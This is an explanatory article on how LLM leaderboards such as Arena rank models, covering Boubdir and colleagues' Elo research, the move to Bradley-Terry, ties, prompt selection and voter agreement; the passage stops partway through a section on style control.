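# What Meriem Boubdir's evaluation research implies for trusting LLM leaderboards and comparisons

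## What did Boubdir and her co-authors find about Elo ratings?

Meriem Boubdir is a machine-learning researcher who evaluates large language models (LLMs). In 2023, at Cohere For AI, the research lab of the company Cohere, she was first author of two papers on comparing models by human votes. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Elo ratings, a scoring method from chess, rank language models reliably. A revised version appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) examines which prompts are worth having annotators judge. The bibliographic index CSAuthors lists one further paper, from her later work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, which concerns fixed test sets rather than votes. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that a model was trained on the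 benchmark now used to test it. It measures how the probability a model assigns to a test item changes when other items from the same set are added to the prompt. The probability usually rises if the model has never seen the set and often falls if the model has memorised it. Boubdir's views on leaderboards, the public tables that rank models, are known from these co-written papers.

*Elo Uncovered* is about what happens after people have voted. In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie. The method suits open-ended questions, whose answers are hard to grade with a program. Its best-known public use is Arena, a voting site that the university research group LMSYS opened in late April 2023. LMSYS announced it on 3 May as Chatbot Arena, and it was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena.

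In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) described how the site worked at launch. A visitor typed any prompt, two anonymous models answered side by side, and the visitor could keep chatting or vote. The models' names appeared only after the vote, and the ratings used only votes from people who had not yet seen them. After about a week, LMSYS had 4,700 votes on nine models. Its own Vicuna-13B led with a rating of 1169, and StableLM came last with 858.

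Nine models make 36 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so there are soon too few votes to cover every pair. LMSYS chose Elo because it expected the method to place a new model after relatively few trials and rank every model in a single order. Zheng and colleagues found that the first ratings predicted the actual win rates between pairs relatively well.

### How a vote moves a rating

An Elo rating is a running score. Before each comparison, the current ratings of the two models, R_A and R_B, give an expected score for model A:

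E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. After the vote, A's rating changes in proportion to the surprise:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

Here S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The K-factor, K, sets how far one result can move a rating. In chess, K is usually 16 for masters and 32 for novices.

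Suppose models A and B both start at 1400, K is 16, and each wins one vote. A wins first. Its expected score was 0.5, so it gains 8 points and rises to 1408, while B falls to 1392. Then B wins. A was now the slight favourite, with an expected score of 0.523, so it loses about 8.4 points. A ends at about 1399.6 and B at about 1400.4. If B wins first and A second, A ends above B, although each model still has one win.

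This is order error, variation that comes only from the order in which the same votes are counted. It is less than a point here, but it grows quickly with K. At K = 64, the same two votes leave the models almost 12 points apart.

The model that won last comes out ahead. Boubdir and colleagues describe the danger differently, as a lasting advantage for a model that happens to do well on the first prompts, and their 2024 conference slides for *Elo Uncovered* repeat the point. For two models, at least, the update rule works the opposite way: it forgets. Between two evenly matched models at K = 16, each new vote shrinks the effect of all earlier votes on the gap by about 5%, so a vote has lost half its influence some 15 votes later. At K = 1 that takes about 240 votes, and at K = 64 about three. (These figures follow from the formula; the paper does not derive them.)

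Giving older games less weight makes sense in chess, because players improve and decline, and last month's games are better evidence of current skill than those of ten years ago. A fixed version of a language model does not change between votes, so an early vote is as informative as a late one, and a method that weights them differently wastes evidence. Boubdir and her co-authors are right on the broader point that a chess formula fits static competitors badly.

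### Reshuffling the same votes

Boubdir and her co-authors measured order error on simulated votes because they needed to know the right answer. Model A won each vote with a fixed probability, which was 0.51, 0.55 or 0.6 in the main runs and as high as 0.9 in an appendix. They simulated 1,000 votes for each pair of models, which they took to be the typical scale of a human evaluation. They then shuffled those same votes into new orders, or permutations. For each permutation, they reset both ratings to 1400 and applied the Elo formula to all 1,000 votes in turn. Finally, they averaged the ratings over different numbers of permutations, from one to 10,000.

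When A won at least 60% of the time, the authors found the ratings highly stable. Near 50%, the two ratings from a single order kept crossing, so which model ranked higher depended on where one stopped. Averaging over many orders fixed this. At a win probability of 55%, the mean over 100 permutations put A consistently ahead. The averages hardly changed beyond 100 permutations, so the authors recommend running at least that many.

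They also tested K values of 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64. With a single order, a higher K made the close cases markedly worse, and B sometimes finished above A. With 100 permutations, a higher K helped because the ratings moved apart faster.

These results are to be expected, because the Elo formula gives later votes more weight. At K = 16, about nine tenths of the final gap between two close models depends on the last 50 votes, so most of the votes in a single pass through 1,000 have little effect on it. Each reshuffling puts different votes at the end, and over a hundred reshufflings nearly every vote falls among the last 50 several times.

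However, the average uses only the votes already collected, so it doesn't correct sampling error, which is separate from order error. If A's true win rate is 51%, it will still lose the majority of 1,000 votes in about one run in four, and no reshuffling will then put it ahead.

### Three models and a missing comparison

Leaderboards rely on a stable order between two models and on transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Without transitivity, a new model's results against a few opponents are weak evidence of how it would do against the rest.

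The authors built four scenarios, each with three models, A, B and C. They simulated votes between A and B and between B and C, mixed them into one sequence, and checked whether the ratings ranked the models in the order A, B, C. The table gives the models' final ratings in that order, rounded to whole points.

| Win probability (A over B; B over C) | One order, K = 1 | 100 orders, K = 1 | One order, K = 16 | 100 orders, K = 16 |
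|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75; 0.75 | 1539, 1390, 1270 | 1529, 1410, 1261 | 1651, 1381, 1168 | 1585, 1406, 1209 |
| 0.75; 0.51 | 1502, 1337, 1360 | 1496, 1343, 1361 | 1509, 1379, 1312 | 1526, 1341, 1333 |
| 0.51; 0.75 | 1438, 1455, 1307 | 1434, 1454, 1312 | 1440, 1481, 1279 | 1460, 1453, 1287 |
| 0.54; 0.51 | 1426, 1390, 1383 | 1420, 1393, 1387 | 1407, 1386, 1406 | 1432, 1393, 1375 |

When both gaps are clear, every setting gives the right order. Errors appear when one pair is nearly equal. In the averaged results at K = 1, C stands 18 or 19 points above B in the scenario where B should narrowly lead, and B stands 20 points above A in the scenario where A should. The authors mark these two cases as failures with a star. Four of the single-order results also have a near-equal pair the wrong way round, but they aren't starred. At K = 16 with 100 permutations, all four scenarios are ranked correctly.

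The simulated ratings failed to recover the order that the authors had built in, but only between neighbours that were almost equal. The authors present this as a sign that transitivity is vulnerable, which is too strong a description. Evidence against transitivity would be a circle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The simulation included no votes between A and C, so it could not have produced such a circle. The ratings could not have shown one either, since three numbers on a scale always have an order. A, the model that ought to beat C, also ranks above C in all sixteen results.

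The starred errors also have a simple cause. In the scenario with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.51, the win probabilities imply ratings of about 1530 for A, 1339 for B and 1332 for C. The averages at K = 16 are very close to these, but at K = 1, C has fallen only to 1361. All three models start at 1400, and C's rating falls only when C does worse against B than their ratings predict. That can't happen much until B's rating has dropped through its losses to A. With steps this small, the votes run out before C gets down to 1332. Boubdir and her co-authors similarly call K = 1 possibly too conservative. More votes or a larger K would help, but reshuffling the votes would not, because C's rating stops short in every order.

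The successes at K = 16 also deserve some caution. Boubdir and her co-authors report a standard error of roughly 3 points for each rating averaged over 100 permutations, so ratings from single orders have a standard deviation of around 30 points. The near-equal pairs are 7 or 8 points apart, which is about right for a 51% win probability but no more than two standard errors. Another 100 permutations could have reversed one of those pairs, so 100 is a bare minimum for models this close.

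### Votes from real people

Boubdir and her co-authors repeated the exercise on human judgments because the bias of real voters, unlike that of simulated coins, is unknown. The two versions of the paper use different sets of human judgments.

The 2023 version reused annotations from the prompt study, which covered 400 prompts, 100 from each of four datasets: everyday dialogue, common-sense questions, sentence-writing from given words, and reading comprehension. The models came from two open families, Google's Flan-T5 and Databricks' Dolly. Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL in 64% of decided votes, and the ratings kept it ahead at every K and every number of permutations. Dolly-v2-7B beat Dolly-v2-12B by only 51% to 49%. The ratings for that pair were volatile when the votes were processed in a single order, but settled with 100 permutations if K was fairly small.

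For the NeurIPS version, Boubdir and colleagues used votes from Arena itself, which LMSYS had published for a prediction contest. They dropped ties, kept ten pairs of models with at least 300 remaining votes, and sampled 300 votes from each pair while preserving the win rates. They found the same pattern. Claude-1 beat the later Claude-2.1 by 59% to 41% and stayed ahead in every setting. Votes between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 (0314 and 0613) were split 51% to 49%. The order of these two was unstable in a single pass and became steadier with 100 or 10,000 permutations, especially at low K.

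This is good evidence that order error is more than an artefact of simulated data, but weaker evidence about which model is better. A 51 to 49 split in 300 votes means 153 against 147. Once the ratings settle, they reflect that six-vote lead, which may be luck.

The authors conclude that real human evaluations do not always preserve transitivity either. They base this on trios such as GPT-4-0314, GPT-4-0613 and Claude-2.1, where the ratings of the two GPT-4 versions cross as K and the number of permutations change. The order held in a second trio, with the stronger GPT-4-1106-preview in place of GPT-4-0314. But the Arena data include the comparison that was missing from the simulation, and the results in the appendix to the NeurIPS version show that the first trio is transitive. GPT-4-0314 beat GPT-4-0613 in 51% of votes, GPT-4-0613 beat Claude-2.1 in 61%, and GPT-4-0314 beat Claude-2.1 in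 65%.

The trio with GPT-4-1106-preview fits even better. That model beat GPT-4-0613 in 67% of votes, and GPT-4-0613 beat Claude-2.1 in 61%. From those two rates, the Elo formula predicts that GPT-4-1106-preview should beat Claude-2.1 about 76% of the time, and it won 75% of their 823 votes. The two trios show that the paper's real-world examples are cases of unstable ratings rather than circular preferences, but they are too few to establish that human preferences among language models are transitive in general.

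### The four guidelines and the missing ties

The authors end with four pieces of advice for anyone who rates language models with Elo:

- Average the ratings over at least 100 permutations.
- Consider a smaller K when win rates are close, to damp the swings.
- Use a higher K when one model is clearly better, so that the ratings separate quickly.
- Do not assume that A will rank above C because A beats B and B beats C, least of all when the models are close.

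The advice on permutations has the best support, from both the simulations and the human votes, and it requires only computing time. Arena instead dealt with vote order by moving to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits one fixed strength per model to all votes at once.

The advice on K is harder to follow. An evaluator would need to know which models are close before computing the ratings that are meant to show this. A leaderboard also includes both close and distant pairs, but the formula normally applies one K to all of them. In the three-model simulation, a small K with 100 permutations was the combination that put the near-equal pair in the wrong order. A small K is safe only with enough votes for the ratings to reach their proper level.

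Boubdir and colleagues recommend caution about assuming transitivity when some pairs of models have no votes, as is nearly always the case on a large leaderboard. The warning is reasonable if it means that a close ranking based on indirect comparisons needs checking.

The main limit Boubdir and her co-authors acknowledge is that they excluded ties. Every simulated vote has a winner, and they removed ties from both sets of human judgments. They propose simulations with three outcomes as future work and give the probability formula in an appendix, but did not run them. The omission matters most for the close pairs that the paper is about. Elo can count a tie as half a win for each side, which narrows the expected gap between them. If a third of all votes between two models were ties, a 59–41 split among the rest would give an average score of only 0.56, and a pair that looked stable would move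 into the range where a single ordering of the votes is unreliable.

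## What did Arena's move from Elo to Bradley-Terry fix, and what did it leave?

Order error arises because the Elo formula processes votes one at a time. That suits a chess federation, but a leaderboard's operator has the complete record of votes and can use it all at once. Arena began doing this in December 2023, when it adopted the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

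### One strength for each model

Bradley-Terry keeps Elo's formula for the expected score and treats it as the chance that model A beats model B, but it finds the ratings differently. It gives each model one fixed strength, choosing the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If the votes are independent, this probability, called the likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of the individual votes, so the order of the votes doesn't affect it.

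Suppose A beat B w times and lost l times. If A wins each vote with probability p, the likelihood is p^w × (1 − p)^l, which is highest when p equals the observed win rate, w / (w + l). Putting that into the formula and solving for the gap gives:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log10(w / l)

Under Bradley-Terry, two models with one win each against the other have a rating gap of zero, whichever won first. The Elo formula at K = 64 put the same two models almost 12 points apart. A record of 60 wins to 40 gives a Bradley-Terry gap of 70 points.

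With many models there is no such shortcut, and a computer has to search for the best fit. At that fit, each model's predicted number of wins against the opponents it met equals the number it won. Elo changes a rating after each vote by a multiple of the surprise, S − E, while Bradley-Terry finds the ratings at which each model's surprises add up to zero.

### What LMSYS changed in December 2023

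LMSYS announced the switch on 7 December 2023 in a post titled *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update*. By its account, the ratings had varied considerably under the ordinary Elo formula when the site launched. LMSYS tried to tune K, then settled on averaging over 1,000 permutations, which gave stable scores. LMSYS adds that "a recent work by Cohere" also observed this, and links to *Elo Uncovered*, which Boubdir and colleagues had submitted on 29 November. LMSYS does not say in the post that the paper caused the switch.

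Arena was thus already averaging across ten times as many permutations as the paper recommends. The paper's results for a single ordering are a fair warning to anyone who runs plain Elo, but they did not describe Arena's leaderboard scores at the time. The averaging also explains why switching to Bradley-Terry changed so little. LMSYS found that the two methods gave very similar mean ratings and almost the same rankings.

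The move improved the confidence intervals. LMSYS had based these on the spread of the 1,000 permuted runs, which reflects how much a single pass of the Elo formula can vary, and it judged them too wide. With Bradley-Terry, it used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of votes at random from the recorded ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the ratings each time. The spread of the refitted ratings estimates sampling error. After the change, new models with few votes had visibly wider intervals than established ones, as they should.

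Arena also came to use the intervals for its ranks. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. An odd side effect is that greater uncertainty can improve a model's rank. If the leader's interval runs from 1440 to 1460, a model rated 1425 with an interval of 1415 to 1435 ranks below it. With fewer votes, the same model might have an interval of 1405 to 1445 and share first place.

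### More votes or more shuffles

Under both Elo and Bradley-Terry, a model with a true win rate of 51% against another model has a one-in-four chance of losing the majority of 1,000 votes and so ranking second. This risk comes from random variation in the votes. The model should win 510 on average, but the standard deviation of that count is about 16.

Telling a 51% win rate from 50% takes about 9,600 votes, enough to shrink the 95% margin of error to one percentage point. Even then, a test would detect a true 51% win rate only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes nearly 20,000 votes. For a true win rate of 55%, the margin only needs to shrink to five points, which takes about 400 votes.

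Averaging over more permutations of the same votes can hide sampling error. Boubdir and colleagues report a standard error of about 3 points for 100 permutations, which would fall to about 0.3 with 10,000. The sampling error on the gap between two nearly equal models with 1,000 votes between them would still be about 11 points, because permutations add no votes.

Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. Those votes are spread over many opponents, so few compare the newcomer with any particular rival. Even if Arena knew every opponent's strength exactly and every match were close, the newcomer's 95% interval would be about 21 points either way, or somewhat less with many ties. A 51% win rate corresponds to a gap of 7 points. The minimum is enough to place a model in roughly the right part of the table, but not to rank it against its neighbours. In LMSYS's December 2023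 table, OpenChat-3.5 stood two points above OpenHermes-2.5, which had 1,180 votes, so their order was little better than chance.

The bootstrap treats votes as independent draws from one population, but Huang and colleagues point out that the same person may cast several votes and that people choose their own prompts. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024 and found 1.71 times as much variance as independent votes would produce. If all of the excess were noise, standard errors would need to be about 30% larger, but some of it may come from the statistical model fitting imperfectly.

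### Two versions of GPT-4

Bradley-Terry assumes that a model doesn't change, so LMSYS stopped pooling the votes for different versions of GPT-4. LMSYS was surprised to find that the March 2023 version (0314) had a rating of 1201 and the June version (0613) only 1152. A 49-point gap implies that the older version would beat the newer one about 57% of the time.

The direct votes between the two versions show a smaller gap. In the Arena data that Boubdir and colleagues used, the March version won 165 of the 324 votes that weren't ties, or 51%. The 95% interval runs from about 45% to 56%, so the predicted 57% falls just outside it. Ties make the mismatch larger because LMSYS counted a tie as half a win. If a third of the votes were ties, a score of 57% would mean winning about 60% of the rest.

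How could the ratings show a clear gap that the direct votes do not? Arena had retired the March version when OpenAI's service moved to the June one on 27 June, so the two had not been on the site together. They had mostly met different opponents in different months. LMSYS offered three possible explanations:

- Arena's users, their prompts or their voting habits had changed since July.
- The comparison was unfair because the March version had not faced the models added later.
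- Users really did prefer the March version.

LMSYS put the March version back online to find out. After 1,000 new votes, it still had strong win rates against other models, which is some evidence against the first two explanations.

The 51–49 split does not settle the matter. LMSYS's ratings drew on votes up to December 2023 against all opponents, whereas Boubdir's figures come from a sample that LMSYS released in 2024. In that sample, the two versions' win rates against Claude-2.1 imply a gap of about 31 points, with a standard error of 25, which is compatible with both the rating gap and no gap. The case does show that a gap in the ratings can rest almost entirely on indirect evidence. Bradley-Terry ratings do not depend on the order of votes, but the method cannot correct for a change in who is voting or what they ask.

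### When two votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, asked how few votes one would have to delete to change the leader. Trying every subset of a large record is impossible, so they estimated how much the gap between two models would change if each vote counted slightly less. They then deleted the votes with the largest estimated effect, refitted the ratings exactly and checked whether the order had flipped. Every flip they report is therefore real, though the search can miss others.

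Deleting two votes (0.003%) from a set of 57,477 Arena votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In each deleted vote, one of these models had lost to a far weaker one, Vicuna-13B or StripedHyena-Nous-7B, on an ordinary programming question. It makes sense that the search for influential votes found upsets, because a vote affects a rating in proportion to how unexpected its result is. A loss to a far weaker model counts nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal.

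Deleting two votes was enough to change the leader mainly because the top two models were so close. With a few thousand votes per model, two votes shift a rating by less than a point. When the researchers removed the second-placed model from the data, they had to delete 38 votes to unseat the leader. A ranking of NBA teams was no more robust, as deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Under Arena's interval-based ranks, it took 29 deletions to change which models held first place.

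The leader usually keeps first place when a small share of votes is deleted at random. When Huang and colleagues randomly deleted 1% of the Arena votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, and when they deleted 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials. In their worst-case test, they searched one fixed set of votes for the most damaging deletion, which they stress is different from measuring sampling error. That test also involves no manipulation, and it cannot show which of the two models is better.

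MT-Bench, which uses 80 designed questions and mostly graduate students as judges, was much more robust. Changing its ranking required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The authors credit the careful questions and expert judges. That may be right, but MT-Bench compared only six models, and wider performance gaps between them would have the same effect.

### Is Bradley-Terry the best choice?

In *Ranking Unraveled* (2024, presented at the ACL conference in 2025), Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues tested Bradley-Terry against Elo, Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko extends Elo with a measure of uncertainty for each model. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers drift from losers towards winners. The table gives the results on 244,978 Arena comparisons among 57 models.

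| Method | Trios kept in the order of their votes | Accuracy on held-out votes (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 0.82 |
| Elo | 68% | 0.90 |
| Glicko | 57% | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 0.77 |

Bradley-Terry best preserved the order in trios where one model beat a second and the second beat a third. Elo predicted best, with an F1 score of 0.90, but that score compares each model's expected number of wins with its actual number, so it does not mean that Elo predicted 90% of votes correctly. On SLAM, a smaller and evenly balanced dataset, all four methods predicted about equally well. Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets like Arena's and Bradley-Terry for most others. They advise against Elo because its results depend heavily on K.

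The case against Bradley-Terry on Arena data is weaker than the table suggests. The authors say it overrates dominant models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But fitting Bradley-Terry makes each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number on the votes used for the fit. If the held-out quarter of the votes was a random sample, the method itself is unlikely to explain a large overestimate there. The treatment of ties or the scaling of the scores may be responsible. The two methods' rankings were also very similar, with a correlation of 0.94.

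Daynauth and colleagues also dispute Boubdir's advice on permutations. They ran Elo twice on the SLAM data, with 10,000 permutations each time, and two models swapped places. This shows that permutations don't guarantee a stable order. However, averages over 10,000 permutations are so precise that models which still swap places must be within about a point of each other. Bradley-Terry would give the same order every time, but the evidence for that order would be no stronger.

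### What to do with ties

About a third of Arena votes are ties, and the basic Bradley-Terry model has no place for them. Arena counts each tie as half a win and half a loss. Ameli and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, call this straightforward but turn to two older models, Rao-Kupper and Davidson, that treat a tie as an outcome with its own probability. In both, a tie becomes more likely as two models get closer in strength. Davidson's version adds one parameter, ν, for how readily people call a tie. If d is the gap in strength, the three outcomes have probabilities in these proportions:

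win : tie : loss = e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2)

The treatment of ties changes the size of the rating gaps. With a third of the votes tied and the rest split 59 to 41, counting ties as half-wins gives a gap of 42 points. Davidson's model estimates the tendency to tie separately, so the gap depends on the decisive votes and comes to 63 points. Both figures are valid, but the first predicts the average score, while the second predicts who wins when there is no tie. A reader who converts a rating gap into a "win rate" needs to know which one it is.

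With only two models, the choice cannot change which is ahead. It could change the order on a full leaderboard, but the effect seems small. Bakshi and colleagues found that a corrected model predicted unseen votes better than plain Bradley-Terry, mostly because it modelled ties, but the leaderboard order barely changed.

### Circles and near-copies

Like Elo, Bradley-Terry cannot represent circular preferences, and Arena's votes contain some. Daynauth and colleagues counted 393 circles of three among their 57 models, about 1.3% of the 29,260 possible trios. Random voting on every pair would produce circles in a quarter of them. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also reports that win rates among a selection of Arena models did not fit a single consistent order, although one model beat all the others.

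Both results use raw majorities, and closely matched models will form some circles by chance. But failing to find a violation of transitivity doesn't prove that transitivity holds, as Toyoda (2026) notes in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. Toyoda's test therefore assumes that transitivity fails and checks whether the votes rule that out.

Toyoda did not apply the test to Arena, but GPT-4-0314, GPT-4-0613 and Claude-2.1 are convenient for it because Boubdir and colleagues sampled 300 votes for each pair. The test statistic is about 14.8, well above the 4.23 needed at the 5% level. The votes are not enough to tell which GPT-4 version is better, but both clearly beat Claude-2.1, which rules out a circle.

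Circles also seem to matter little for prediction. Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that allow them predicted unseen votes almost no better. They found a different fault in the single score. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what Bradley-Terry predicts, so a predicted 70% win rate becomes 76%. Between different sizes of one model generation, the factor was 1.26. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

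The authors attribute this to near-copies sharing most of their habits, which leads voters to compare them on the few points where they differ. Choosing between unrelated models is more a matter of taste. The factor for versions drops to 1.19 when ties count as half-wins, as on Arena. A smaller set of newer votes from 2025 points the same way, with less certainty. One exception is that votes between the two GPT-4 versions were closer than the ratings predicted.

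The fault affects the estimated odds of one model beating another more than it affects the ranking, but it also affects the comparison developers most often want, between a new version of a model and the one it replaces. A few thousand direct votes between the two versions are better evidence for that comparison than the gap between their leaderboard scores.

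## Do the choice of prompts and the quality of human judgment change who wins?

Elo and Bradley-Terry both take the votes as given. A correctly calculated rating can still mislead if the prompts were unusual or the voters shared a bias. Boubdir's second paper deals with the prompts.

### Finding the prompts that separate two models

A tie takes as much of an annotator's time as a decisive vote but does less to separate two models. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023), Boubdir, Kim and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would produce a clear winner, so that annotators could judge those first. Their method, prompt prioritization, has four steps:

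1. Both models answer every prompt.
2. Each model reports the probability it gave to every token (a word or part of a word) in its own answer.
3. A formula turns the two lists of probabilities into one dissimilarity score.
4. Annotators start with the highest-scoring prompts and stop when the budget runs out.

The authors tried two formulas. Here a_i is the probability of the i-th token in model A's answer, and b_i is the same for model B:

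KL divergence = Σ a_i × log(a_i / b_i)

Cross-entropy = −Σ a_i × log(b_i)

The authors first scale each list to add up to 1. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero when they are identical. Cross-entropy is high when A was confident at the points where B was unsure.

Both formulas normally compare two distributions over the same set of outcomes. Here, the fifth token of one answer may be a different word from the fifth token of the other, so the scores compare how confident the models were in each token, not what the answers mean. If both models gave every token a probability of 0.9, the KL divergence would be zero even if one wrote "yes" and the other "no". The paper's own examples show that the sorting is rough. One pair in the top fifth is two sentences about a man riding down a road, which differ only in whether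 the cart has a horse.

Even so, the scores did predict ties for some models. The table shows how the number of ties changed in the top 20% of prompts, compared with a random selection.

| Models compared | KL divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-T5-XL | −54.6% | −51.2% |
| Dolly-v2-12B and Dolly-v2-7B | −22.4% | −6.8% |
| Flan-T5-XXL and Dolly-v2-12B | +1.4% | −9.9% |

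The paper's headline figure of 54% is the best of these results. For that pair, the top half of the ranked prompts still had 49% fewer ties, so about three quarters of all the ties were in the bottom half. In a fourth comparison, between MPT-7B and Falcon-7B, KL divergence again did better than cross-entropy.

Boubdir and her co-authors attribute the weaker results across families to unrelated models tying less often, which leaves less to gain. They averaged the judgments of up to ten annotators and called a close result a tie, with a threshold of 0.2 for models of the same family and 0.1 for the others. The looser threshold accounts for some of the extra ties within families.

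The authors also computed Elo ratings from only the top 20% to 30% of prompts. With either formula, the two same-family pairs kept the order they had with all the data. With 30% of the prompts in random order, both pairs were reversed.

This is weaker support than it seems, because a single random order of votes can easily give misleading Elo ratings. For the Dolly models, the "gold standard" is doubtful because the gap is 5.6 points and vote order alone gives a standard error of about 4. The Flan-T5 gap of 65 points is a better test. Prioritized prompts also drove the ratings further apart early on, which helps to pick a winner but exaggerates the difference a user would notice on ordinary prompts.

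### When the selected prompts pick a different winner

When there are fewer ties, reaching a verdict takes fewer human judgments, but that verdict applies to the selected prompts. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has 100 prompts and sorts them by dissimilarity.

| Prompts | A wins | B wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 most dissimilar | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Other 80 | 17 | 33 | 30 |
| All 100 | 30 | 37 | 33 |

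B wins on the full set, but an evaluator who stops after 20 prompts will report that A won by 13 to 4. The tie rate is 15% instead of 33%, a cut of 55%, so the method seems to have worked as well as it did for Flan-T5. The winner could change in this way if A were better at puzzles, where the answers diverge, and B slightly better at everyday requests, where they look alike. Hiring more annotators for the same 20 prompts would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong result.

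Boubdir and colleagues warn that their method may over-represent some kinds of challenge and under-represent areas where the models behave alike. They intend it for setting priorities within a budget, not for discarding prompts. An evaluator could correct for this by also judging a random sample of the remaining prompts, though the paper does not test this remedy. If the evaluator judged 20 of the other 80, each of those results would count four times.

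The method also requires token probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. It needs a pool of prompts to sort, but Arena's visitors write their own.

### Arena Expert

Arena also selects prompts, but after the vote and by a different rule. In November 2025 it introduced Arena Expert, a separate ranking based on the hardest 5.5% of prompts. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena identifies these prompts by how specific they are and how much depth of reasoning they require, and they separate models more sharply. An older category, Hard, includes about a third of all prompts.

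The choice of prompts can reverse a ranking. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, an analysis of data from 1 December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 has a rating of 1460 on general prompts, just behind Grok 4.1 at 1465. On Expert prompts, Opus 4.5 leads by 1545 to 1440, which implies that it would beat Grok 4.1 about 65% of the time. The Expert ratings have more sampling error because they use a small share of the votes, but even with only 500 Expert votes per model, a 105-point gap would be about five standard errors.

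Arena Expert has an advantage over prompt prioritization. Its rule depends on the prompt rather than on how two particular answers differ, so readers can tell what kind of question the ranking covers. The reason the ranking changes is less clear. LMArena credits expert users' higher standards, but the people who write the hard prompts also judge the answers, so the effect of the questions can't be separated from the effect of the voters.

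The topic of the prompts also affects how often a model wins. In a later paper also titled *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. An overall rating averages over these differences, weighting each topic by how often people happened to ask about it.

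### How often judges agree

Boubdir's annotators agreed with one another about 70% of the time. To check Arena's voters, Chiang and colleagues gave graduate students at Berkeley 160 past comparisons from each of two pairs of models. These experts did not know which model was which, and spent three to five minutes checking the facts in each comparison. They agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 90% of the time on one pair and 79% on the other.

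These rates are less reassuring than they look, because both pairs (GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B and against GPT-3.5-Turbo) were lopsided, and judges who nearly always prefer the same model will often agree by chance. Voters chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, and the first expert did so 89% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two people choosing independently at those rates would agree on about 75% of comparisons, slightly more than the actual 73%.

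Newer studies give a wide range:

- *BigCodeArena* (2025) had two experienced programmers run the code from 470 sessions and vote again. They agreed with the original voters 80% and 86% of the time, and with each other 83%. Agreement remained substantial after a correction for chance.
- *Search Arena* (2025) found 68% agreement between users and experts on 100 answers based on web searches, with ties excluded. Chance would give 50%.
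- Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 paid participants to judge pairs from an older dataset. They matched the existing labels only 56% of the time.

The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but people may agree more when they can test an answer by running it.

### Random disagreement shrinks gaps

Disagreement between judges does little harm to a ranking if it is random. Suppose that every prompt has one better answer and that judges make mistakes independently and at the same rate. If two judges agree 70% of the time, each is wrong about 18% of the time. A model that gives the better answer in 60% of comparisons will then win about 56% of them, and its lead will shrink from 70 rating points to 44. The order of the models stays the same, but establishing it takes about two and a half times as many votes.

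The Berkeley check fits this pattern. Voters and experts both preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B, but its win rate was 81% with voters, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 250 points, and 87% and 89% with experts, which correspond to gaps of 330 and 370.

In September 2025, Arena began filtering out people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, on the grounds that their votes are arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues had earlier tested a method of this kind, which compares a person's votes with past votes on the same pairs of models. At its stricter setting, it caught 13 of 25 users the researchers had picked out for repetitive or meaningless prompts, and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users.

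No such filter can remove a preference that most voters share. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 55% of the votes because voters like length. It will lead by 35 points, and a million more votes will only narrow the interval around that misleading figure.

### Length, formatting and position

Voters do seem to have such a taste. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which estimates the effect of style together with the strength of each model. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

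log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ × d

The β terms are the models' strengths, d is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight voters give to that difference. For length, d is based on the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Similar terms cover headers, bold text and lists.

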